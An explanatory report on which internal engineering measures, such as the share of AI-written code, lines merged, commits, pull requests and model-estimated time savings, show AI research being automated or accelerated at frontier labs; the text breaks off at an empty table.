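# Which internal engineering measures indicate that AI research is being automated

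## What would automated AI research look like in a lab's records?

Companies that build AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps with little supervision, write code, start experiments and look for faults in training runs. As people and agents work, a company's tools record code merged, jobs run, agent sessions and other activity. These records are called engineering telemetry. In 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published some of their telemetry as evidence that AI was speeding up AI development.

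A lab's code output can grow much faster than its overall research progress, because a lot of work lies between a merged line of code and a better model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet in April the company had judged AI's effect to be "well short of" a doubling of its overall pace of progress, a statement that Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares with the code figure. After eleven weeks examining Anthropic, METR has since estimated that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). That is still far less than the eightfold increase in code.

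### The path of one idea

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would make fewer arithmetic errors if its training data included worked solutions in which someone makes a mistake and corrects it. At first the idea appears only in a message to colleagues or a planning document, and perhaps in an agent session where the researcher asked for earlier experiments on the subject. These records are easy to search, but counting them is nearly useless because a paragraph that redirects a month of work counts the same as one that changes nothing.

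Next, a person or an agent writes the code to generate the worked solutions, mix them into the training data and set up a comparison. Version-control software stores the author, time and number of lines of each commit, or saved set of changes. If an agent writes the code, the company also has a log of how long the agent ran, how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it used, and how often the researcher stepped in. Anthropic uses a model to judge whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar classifier.

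The researcher bundles the commits into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that must pass checks and review before joining the shared codebase. The pull request records reviewers' comments and when it was opened and merged, which shows how long the change waited to merge. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge.

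The researcher then trains two small models, one with the new data and one without, and the scheduling software logs which chips each job used, when it started and finished, and whether it crashed. If a job crashes, the researcher may post a question in an internal help channel. OpenAI counts the posts in one of its main support channels, and the number has fallen during 2026. The company attributes the decline to agents that are good at troubleshooting, and it knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions.

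When the jobs finish, the evaluation scores go into a database, and someone has to interpret them. Arithmetic might improve by a point while general writing gets slightly worse. The scores stay on file, but the decision about whether to accept that trade may be recorded only in a chat thread. If the team accepts it, they repeat the test at larger scale and eventually add the new data to a core training run, which produces the company's next main model. In the records of that run, the idea appears as one changed setting among many. The finished model's benchmark scores, which come months later, combine the effect of this idea with the effects of every other change and of a larger training run.

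The easiest things to count come from the middle of the research process, but the choices that determine an idea's value come mostly at the start and end. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up everything else. AI researchers interviewed in 2024 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, said that hypotheses were quick to form and implementation was slow, and they considered both crucial. Coding agents now work on implementation.

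Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, sorting more than sixty tasks at frontier AI companies into six phases. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks.

| Phase | What it covers | In the arithmetic example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to start, continue and fund | Whether the idea deserves a month of someone's time |
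| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | The plan to compare two small models |
| Build | Code and datasets | The worked solutions and the code that mixes them in |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | The two jobs, and their crashes |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Weighing better arithmetic against worse writing |
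| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The write-up that wins a place in the core run |

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task, and a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are its staff's own impressions.

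OpenAI has sorted the tokens that its researchers' coding agents use into the six phases. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and run monitoring then rose notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction throughout. This suggests that people still make most of the decisions, but the evidence is weak because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

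### Automation and acceleration

The same records often serve as evidence of both automation and acceleration. Automation means AI doing research tasks that people used to do, whether or not research gets faster. Acceleration means research advancing faster than it would without AI help, whoever does the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, proposing some metrics for the extent of automation and others for its effects, and warns that no single metric tracks either perfectly.

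Automating part of a job can fail to speed it up. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers used AI tools for part of their coding and thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. Kwa recounts that they were actually about 20% slower on average. The tools were primitive by today's standards, and some of the developers had little practice with them. Still, anyone who looked only at how much of the code AI wrote would have seen automation and might well have inferred a speed-up.

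The reverse case, in which research speeds up without being automated, is less obvious. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls on another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic cites the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done, so AI did not take over anyone's task. But if researchers had been losing hours to those errors, their own work would now go faster, even though they still did it by hand.

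### Four meanings of a speed-up

A claim that AI makes staff "four times as productive" can have several meanings. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He wrote it after Anthropic published a fourfold figure for its Mythos Preview model without making clear what it measured.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. A researcher works 40 hours a week, half on code and half on other work such as reading, meetings and deciding what to try. With agents, she gets as much coding done in one hour as she used to in ten, so the code she produced in 20 hours last week would have taken her 200 hours by hand. Suppose that 40 of those 200 hours would have gone into code that mattered to her research, and the rest into dashboards and extra charts of no real value.

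| Notion | What it asks | Her week |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would staff have to work, without AI, to be equally productive? | 1.5 (60 useful hours of work in 40) |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times more staff of the same quality would the company need, without AI? | More than 1.5, perhaps 2 or 3 |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would the same work have taken without AI? | 5.5 (220 hours against 40) |
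| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work did AI do? | 91% (200 hours of 220), if AI gets credit for all the code |

The gap between 5.5 and 1.5 comes from task substitution, in which people shift towards tasks that AI has made faster, including some they would not otherwise have done. Current work acceleration counts the weeks she would have needed to build the dashboards by hand, even though she would not have built them without AI. The 91% is even easier to misread. Inferring an elevenfold speedup because people do only an eleventh of the work would overstate the speedup by a factor of seven in this example. Greenblatt also raises the question of who gets credit for the time she spent learning enough to instruct the agent, which has no clear answer.

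Parallel labor acceleration has to be a larger number than serial acceleration because adding researchers helps less than speeding up the existing ones. More researchers must coordinate, and some steps cannot start until others finish. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold serial speed-up to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring, however many people it hired.

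Greenblatt treats serial labor acceleration (hereafter "researcher uplift") as one of the most relevant quantities for judging how close AI is to automating its own development.

### Why the whole moves less than the part

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

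If half the work becomes ten times faster, that half takes 5% of the job's original time and the unchanged half still takes 50%. The whole job then takes 55% of its original time, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even if the faster half took no time at all, the job would be only twice as fast. Speeding up a larger share of the work helps far more. If nine tenths of it becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 5.3 times faster.

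As Anthropic's staff pushed more code around the organization, human code review became a bottleneck. OpenAI expects that, more generally, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

The law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but at Anthropic it has clearly changed. Kwa shows that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project still needed code and other work in the old proportions, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would take as long as before. For code to have risen eightfold, staff must be producing more of it relative to other work. How much uplift the eightfold figure implies depends on how valuable the additional code is.

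Faster researchers also need computing power to run their experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who considered an extreme scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would be a likely bottleneck even with 900 times the cognitive labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the dependence as mutual, since without researchers there is nothing worth running on the compute.

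Better methods are not the only source of better models, either. Companies also improve them by training with more computing power. That leaves three quantities to keep apart:

- Researcher uplift concerns the staff alone.
- The algorithmic progress multiplier is how many times faster a lab finds better methods because of AI help. If computing power for experiments does not grow in step with uplift, this multiplier will be the smaller of the two.
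- The overall progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities advance because of AI help, counting both better methods and larger training runs. It is smaller again if the growth of training runs stays on its old path.

Kwa thinks this is probably why his estimate for Anthropic's researchers was above two while the company's estimate for its overall progress was below two.

### Lagging, inflating and misleading

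The scores of publicly released models lag behind changes inside a company, because the company can use its strongest models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, but this argument fails when the internal models are included.

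A measure inflates when it moves in the right direction but overstates the change. Lines of code are the standard example, and Anthropic itself calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa's examples of barely useful code come from METR's staff, who have had AI build things like a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

A measure misleads when it changes for reasons unrelated to automation. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, researchers allocated 59.2% less computing power to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the Astra-class figure alone would have wrongly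 suggested that research had collapsed.

Errors of this kind affect forecasts of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI capabilities rise once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Better models speed up research, which produces better models, and the strength of that loop depends partly on how much today's models already contribute. Forecasters have mostly lacked a measure of that contribution, so they have extended trends in what they could measure from outside the labs, such as computing power or the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI calls this habit streetlighting.

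The missing figure for researcher uplift could change a forecast a great deal. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe that the true uplift was fourfold, his median estimate for the arrival of an AI that automates coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Good evidence on uplift exists, but little of it is public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

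## What does the share of code written by AI show?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. At Anthropic the share has since risen from the low single digits to more than 80%, and executives at OpenAI and Google quote similar numbers. Engineers at these companies now leave most of the typing to AI, but the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much more they get done. The figures are also hard to compare because companies count different things.

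### The 90% forecast

Amodei added that after twelve months AI might be writing essentially all code, though programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and decide on its overall design. He did not say whose code he meant. In September 2025, as the six months ended, he said AI was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He later told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

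Several news articles reported the first answer without the second. Greenblatt checked the claim in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. He concluded that AI wrote about 50% of the lines the company merged, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If he also counted all other code that was at all useful, such as single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Greenblatt judged the forecast false because people usually mean merged code when they talk about how much code an engineer has written. He expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it.

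Staff soon gave higher figures. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote that he had not written any code for over two months, and that "pretty much 100%" of code across the company was AI-generated. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a lower company-wide figure of 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

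Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish an official number and explain how it was measured. Anthropic did so briefly in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline about the document.

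Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic had not announced 90% for merged code, though its figure of "more than 80%" does not rule it out. If Amodei meant the whole software industry, he was much further off. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that developers at over 400 companies put the AI-written share at 51.9% on average in the second quarter of 2026.

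### Attributing a line to AI

The account that commits a line of code may not belong to whoever wrote it. If an engineer commits Claude's code under her own name, the code looks like hers unless a record links it to Claude. An agent can leave such a record by committing through its own account or by crediting itself in a note on the commit. A company can also compare merged lines with its agents' session logs.

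All of these methods miss some code. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex* counts 5.1 million commits and pull requests by OpenAI's coding agent on public GitHub as of June 2026, and describes such counts as minimums. It describes a count as exact when the agent works through its own bot. Counts that rely on an agent declaring credit for its work can vary by 30% to 40% between measurements.

The AI share is also hard to measure when people and AI edit the same code. Suppose Claude drafts a function, an engineer rewrites half of it, and Claude then reformats the whole file. Depending on the counting rule, the AI share of that function could be anything from half to all of it. DX asks developers to judge how much of their code AI generated "without major human rewrites". The average answer rose from 27.4% to 51.9% in one quarter. DX warns that developers may leave out code from fully autonomous workflows,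 or exaggerate if they think that using AI counts towards their performance. DX treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work people delegate, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's count of lines.

Anthropic's figure is the share of lines merged to production that its attribution system can trace to Claude. The company calls it conservative for two reasons. The system has gaps, and the lines it cannot trace to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand either. (Programmers have long used ordinary software to generate repetitive code from templates.)

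The low starting share may also be partly an artifact of how AI-written code is detected. Before coding agents, Anthropic's staff copied snippets from chatbots into their text editors. A system that looks for traces of an agent would probably attribute those snippets to the person who pasted them, so some of the rise since early 2025 could come from AI's work becoming easier to detect. That can hardly explain a climb from a few percent to over 80%, but it makes the early part of the trend less reliable.

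### Merged code, useful code, all code

Greenblatt's two estimates show how much AI's share depends on which code is counted. Suppose that Anthropic merged 100 lines, of which AI wrote 50, and that AI also wrote all the useful code that was not merged. The overall share would reach 90% only if there were 400 unmerged lines, making AI's total 450 of 500. Even a 70% share would require about 67 unmerged lines. With Anthropic's later figures, less unmerged code would be required. If AI wrote 80% of merged lines, an equal number of unmerged AI-written lines would bring the overall share to 90%.

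Both denominators are defensible. A script that runs one experiment and is then discarded can matter more to research than a thousand merged lines, so leaving scripts out misses a lot of work. But scripts take almost no effort to produce with AI, so including them raises the AI-written share whenever people ask for more of them. "All code" is an even less precise denominator. Greenblatt excluded synthetic training data and code that models write during their own training, because these could far exceed everything that employees produce.

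Counting lines also gives more credit to whoever writes longer code. DX observes that AI tends to use more lines than people do. If AI wrote 80% of the lines but used two where a person would use one, it would account for only two thirds of what the code does.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's figures are vaguer than Anthropic's. According to a conference report on techyes.pages.dev, chief executive Sam Altman said at the company's 2025 developer conference that almost all new code at OpenAI "is written by Codex users". That includes code those users typed themselves, so if an engineer asks Codex for one function and types the rest, all of her code counts.

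In spring 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code and that it was "hard to know what percent is not". The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) points out that this could mean AI wrote 80% of the lines, or that it had some part in 80% of the coding work, even if only by suggesting the end of a line. Brockman's qualification fits the looser meaning better. He had also recently used 80% for the share of typical engineering tasks that models could do after December 2025, up from about 20% before, but that figure doesn't show how many of those tasks the models actually did.

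Google's figures cover a longer period. McKenna (2024) reported that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024. *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the share reached 50% in fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Google describing this code as AI-generated and approved by engineers, which sounds closer to merged code than to everything AI wrote. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that engineers had moved from prompting an AI for code to supervising teams of agents, so a percentage point in 2026 probably involves more delegation than one in 2024.

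### The same share at very different outputs

Even a perfectly measured share would not show whether a company produces more code than before. Take a team that wrote 100 lines a day by hand before it had AI:

| Case | Human lines | AI lines | Total | AI share | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 1× |
| AI replaces typing | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 1× |
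| AI adds to typing | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 90% | 10× |
| AI slows the team down | 5 | 45 | 50 | 90% | 0.5× |

A share of 90% means that AI writes nine lines for each line that a person writes. To get from there to output, one also has to know how much people still write compared with what they wrote before. If *h* is that fraction and *s* is the AI share, then

output compared with before = *h* / (1 − *s*).

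With *s* at 0.9, output is ten times *h*, and *h* could be almost anything.

Greenblatt guessed that a 90% share makes engineers less than twice as productive, rather than ten times as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. He also thought that staff at an AI company might use AI more than efficiency alone would justify, to learn how to use it well and to test their own product. A reader of his post objected that good developers are responsible for the quality of the code they merge. The reader would have been surprised by a gain below fourfold unless standards had collapsed.

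The objection gives some reason to doubt that merged AI code is mostly junk. But sound code can still be unimportant. Greenblatt gives the example of a web interface for viewing experiment results, which would pass review and raise the share of code written by AI.

### The missing typists

Anthropic's 80% share produces an odd result when combined with the eightfold rise in its merged code per engineer. If Claude wrote 80% of the new volume, the remaining 20% comes to

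8 × 0.20 = 1.6

times everything the typical engineer merged per day in 2024. Since Claude's share was "more than 80%", 1.6 is an upper limit. At a share of 85% the remainder would be 1.2 times the old volume.

If the figures are taken at face value, engineers could be typing up to 60% more code than they did before they had agents. That contradicts what they report. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months, and Cherny said in June that he had not written a line by hand for eight months (Fortune, 2026).

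More likely, people did not type most of the remainder. If engineers still write a quarter as much by hand as they did in 2024, their lines make up about 3% of merged code (0.25 out of 8). With an attributed share of 80%, the other 17% would be Claude's work that the system failed to detect, plus the output of ordinary code generators. If engineers type no more than they did in 2024, they account for at most one line in eight, so at least 87.5% of the merged code was not typed by people.

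This arithmetic is rough because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer, and a few very prolific people could change the result. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's engineers type even less code than its 80% figure implies. It also means that subtracting the AI share from 100% is a poor way to estimate how much code people write.

### Adoption, and then a ceiling

The share of code written by AI is good evidence of adoption. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from almost zero in early 2025 to more than half within about fifteen months, and no plausible attribution error could produce a change that large. Other organizations lagged well behind at the start of 2026. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions Americans put on GitHub.

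But employees may use an AI tool more than its usefulness justifies, especially at a company that sells it. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's paper on its employees' near-universal use of Codex does not address whether the company encourages them to use it. Meta has set a target for the share of its code written by AI, according to Semafor. Such a target gives engineers a reason to use AI even when typing the code themselves would be quicker.

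The share also shows only who typed the code, regardless of who decided what it should do and whether to accept it. One engineer might specify every function in detail and reject three out of four drafts, while another might write a one-sentence prompt and merge whatever the AI produces. AI wrote 100% of the code in both cases, but the second engineer delegated far more of the work.

As the share approaches 100%, it can no longer reflect even large improvements in AI. Cherny's own share has been 100% since late 2025, before Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. In the six months to May 2026, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points, but Cherny's share could not rise. Anthropic's overall share in May was at most 20 points below 100%, and part of that gap was due to code generators and incomplete attribution. The measured share could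 therefore rise because someone fixed the attribution system, or stay below 100% even after engineers stopped writing code by hand. By August the company was reporting only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code. It still did not believe that AI had made its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure with more room to grow. It covers research and development tasks of all kinds and uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how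 staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

By August, Claude was at least collaborating on over 90% of the work, so that threshold is already about as uninformative as the share of code. But Claude led only 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. That increase happened while the share of code was already too high to rise much. The measure's main weakness is that Claude assigns the ratings, and its errors could shift the result in either direction.

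## Do more lines, commits and merged pull requests mean more work done?

AI's share of the code can't exceed 100%, but the amount of code a company merges can keep growing as its agents improve. Counts of lines, commits and merged pull requests therefore remain informative after AI has taken over writing the code, but all three can rise without more work getting done.

Suppose an engineer wants crashed training jobs to restart automatically. The feature would take 300 lines if written by hand, and 550 if written by an agent that produces wordier code.

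| How the feature reaches the shared codebase | Lines | Commits | Merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes it by hand | 300 | 5 | 1 |
| An agent writes it and saves after every step | 550 | 25 | 1 |
| An agent writes it, and the team's software combines the commits on merging | 550 | 1 | 1 |
| An agent writes it in three parts, and the software combines the commits in each | 550 | 3 | 3 |

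The company gets the same feature in every row.

### Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines

The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed level from 2021 through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Kwa puts the figure at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

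The chart behind these figures shows lines per "active contributor", meaning anyone who has authored merged code in the past twelve months. That definition can skew the average in either direction. If Claude enables a salesperson to merge one small fix, she counts as a contributor for a year and lowers the average. If occasional contributors stop coding, the average rises even though nobody is producing more. Kwa thinks this second effect is unlikely to be large.

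Anthropic describes the eightfold figure in one place as an average and in another as the typical engineer's output. The two could differ a lot if a few people merge very large amounts of code. The company says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the count.

Code can get longer without anyone trying to pad it. The verbosity factor is the ratio of lines in AI-assisted code to lines in human code for the same function. The best public evidence on it comes from METR's early-2025 trial, which allowed AI on some tasks and not on others. Kwa compared the pull requests of the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds. Pull requests written with AI allowed added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines as the others (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls the central estimate "sketchy".

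| Verbosity factor | What remains of the eightfold rise |
|---|---|
| 1.22 | 6.6 times |
| 1.83 | 4.4 times |
| 2.57 | 3.1 times |

Data from ten developers using early-2025 models isn't enough to determine how wordy Claude's code is now. Some of the extra lines may also be useful, such as tests that a person in a hurry would have skipped. Still, even the largest correction in the table leaves a threefold rise.

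Kwa also argues that verbosity can explain little of the later rise in output from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was at 2.5 and, by his account, newer models aren't much wordier than earlier ones. Dividing the whole series by 1.83 puts output at only 1.4 times the old level at the end of 2025, which would mean that nearly all the real growth came in the first half of 2026. Kwa acknowledges that his argument is weaker if engineers stop noticing bloat once they have too much code to read, because verbosity could then grow along with output.

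### Commits depend on habit

Authors decide when to save their changes as a commit. One engineer might commit every ten minutes and another once a day, while an agent may commit after each step of its plan. Commit counts also depend on how a team merges its work. In a squash merge, the version-control software combines all the commits in a pull request into one before adding it to the main branch. When a team switches to squash merging, the number of commits on that branch drops at once, even though the team's work hasn't changed.

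Squashing can also erase the notes that credit AI. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, by the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, describes 245 pull requests that lost their AI credit this way. Honeycomb's engineers had to recover it from the original branches.

The most widely quoted commit figures cover all of GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that there were 1 billion commits in 2025 and now 275 million a week, on pace for 14 billion in 2026. Anthropic repeats the comparison as a sign of how fast code production is growing, but dates the weekly figure to mid-2026.

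Much of that fourteenfold growth may come from a change in what GitHub counts. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), gave nearly 100 million commits for August 2025, then a record. But GitHub has since counted 7.38 billion commits for September 2026, more than five times as many as in September 2025, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* puts the growth at sixfold. Those growth rates imply between 1.2 and 1.5 billion commits in September 2025 on the newer count. That is at least twelve times what *Octoverse* reported for the month before, and more than it reported for the whole year.

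Daigle's 275 million commits a week is about 1.2 billion a month, roughly the level that the newer count implies for September 2025. If his yearly total used the old definition and his weekly rate the new one, commits may hardly have grown by April. They grew afterwards, and Campbell (2026) reported the doubling in August in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*.

The year-on-year figures from October 2026 are a better guide. Tom's Hardware reports that commits grew sixfold and merged pull requests fourfold, so there are now about one and a half times as many commits per merged pull request. Either people and agents are committing their work more often, or more of their commits never get merged. Neither explanation would make commits a better measure of finished work.

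These totals also come from a platform that keeps gaining users. More than 36 million developers joined in the year before the 2025 report, so activity would have risen even if each person had done the same amount as before. GitHub also found that new projects containing a settings file for AI agents had eight times the commits of new projects without one. EconoTimes points out that this doesn't show the file caused the extra commits. Busy projects may be more likely to set up agents.

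### What a merged pull request leaves out

Because pull requests go through checks and review before they are merged, the count of merged pull requests excludes abandoned attempts, broken drafts and most of the twenty or so intermediate saves an agent makes. Like the count of merged lines, it also misses single-use scripts.

The number of merged pull requests at Anthropic has grown much less than the number of lines of code. *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% as staff took up Claude Code. The announcement doesn't date the rise, but it says Claude Code was then helping to write 70% to 90% of the company's code, the same range a spokesperson gave in January 2026. If the 67% rise was measured in the last quarter of 2025, from the same baseline as the line count, the average pull request was then about 1.5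 times as long as at the baseline (2.5 times the lines divided by 1.67 times the pull requests). If it was measured in the first quarter of 2026, the average pull request was about 3.5 times as long.

Anthropic calls pull requests "an incomplete measure of developer velocity" but a close proxy for shipping features and fixing bugs. It had a commercial reason to favor this measure, because it was launching a tool that counts customers' AI-assisted pull requests.

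The number of merged pull requests is easy to distort because a request can be any size. An engineer can submit a 600-line change whole, or split it into six requests of 100 lines that are easier for a colleague to check. Agents make splitting easier, which raises the count, but they also make it tempting to build an entire feature in one go, which lowers it. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, found that the median request at the roughly 400 companies in its data grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. DX attributes this growth to AI's wordiness.

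The evidence doesn't clearly show whether the extra code in larger pull requests is more thorough or just wordier. *What Data from 20 Million Pull Requests Reveal About AI Transformation* (Arcolano, 2025) uses data from roughly 1,000 companies, collected by Jellyfish, another seller of engineering analytics. It reports that pull requests were 18% larger at companies where developers used AI whenever they coded. The requests changed about as many files as before, so the extra code went into the same places.

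The number of pull requests also depends on how a company organizes its code. If three services are in three repositories, a change that affects all of them takes at least three pull requests, while a company that keeps everything in one repository might need only one. Arcolano therefore advises teams to compare their count with their own past counts rather than with another company's.

### The same count at other companies

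Other companies' results range from a small rise to more than a doubling. DX followed 40 companies from November 2024 to February 2026 and found that pull requests rose by about 10% while AI use rose by 65% on average. Arcolano found that the number of pull requests merged per engineer roughly doubled between no use of AI and full use.

These results may be closer than they look. The median company in Jellyfish's data used AI for about 22% of its coding time in summer 2024, and a 65% increase would bring that to 36%. If throughput rises in a straight line and doubles as AI use goes from 0% to 100% of coding time, going from 22% to 36% raises it by about 11%, which is nearly what DX found. This is only a rough check, because the two firms probably measure AI use differently, but it suggests that DX's gain may be small more because AI use grew little than because AI has little effect.

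Readers of DX's newsletter made similar objections. One argued that companies whose AI use had grown by only 65% since 2024 had not really adopted it. Others complained that the study left out the size of pull requests and the features delivered, and asked whether it missed teams that commit straight to the main branch without opening pull requests. The objection about size is serious, because a company that merged 10% more pull requests, each 64% longer, would merge 80% more lines.

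Averages also hide large differences between companies and between engineers. Arcolano found a fourfold rise where code was kept in few repositories and almost no relationship where it was most scattered. He suspects that AI tools work less well when the information they need is spread across repositories, but he hasn't shown that this explains the difference.

At Honeycomb, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. The median engineer's output rose by only 45% after February 2026, and the largest increases were among the most prolific engineers. Before February, the top engineer in a given week merged 3 to 6 times the baseline, and by April this had risen to 8 to 12 times. Different people led from month to month, so the average did not depend on the same few people.

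Some of Honeycomb's AI-credited pull requests also replaced work that people used to do without AI. Requests credited to AI rose from almost none to between 150 and 200 a week, while those without AI credit fell from about 120 to between 60 and 80. The weekly total therefore rose by roughly 90 to 160, less than the number of AI-credited requests.

Vendors supplied all these figures. DX and Jellyfish sell productivity measurement, and their customers aren't a random sample of software companies. Honeycomb's founders had asked everyone to double their productivity within a year, and the company hired engineers and reorganized during the same period. Honeycomb warns that it can't isolate AI's contribution. None of these companies trains frontier models, so their results are better evidence of how the count behaves than of how fast AI research is moving.

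### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

Researchers have tried to account for differences in the size of each piece of work by giving an AI model a record of it and asking how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Anthropic estimated time savings from Claude conversations, and METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) later developed the approach for coding agents, using 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff.

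One model summarized each session but kept the code changes in full. A second model identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the results. Its instructions excluded rejected or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and then fixed. Without these exclusions, an agent that introduced bugs and fixed them would seem to have saved more time than one that wrote correct code the first time.

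METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three, and most were too high. That is accurate enough to tell a twofold saving from a hundredfold one, but not from a threefold one. For one staff member, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates. So the estimates contain information that a line count lacks, but inflated line counts would probably still inflate them somewhat.

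Epoch AI applied the idea to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It collected 7,524 pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026 and focused on 41 core contributors with permission to change the repository. For each request, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google read the description, the commit messages, the line counts and a sample of the code. Each model estimated how many hours one engineer who already knew the codebase would need to produce exactly that change by hand, and Epoch AI used the middle of the three estimates.

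It then divided each request's hours evenly among the days on which its author made commits, and added up each contributor's hours for each day. A total above 24 hours is more work than anyone could do unaided in a day.

| Quarter | Days worked by the 41 contributors | Share estimated at 12 hours or more | Share estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
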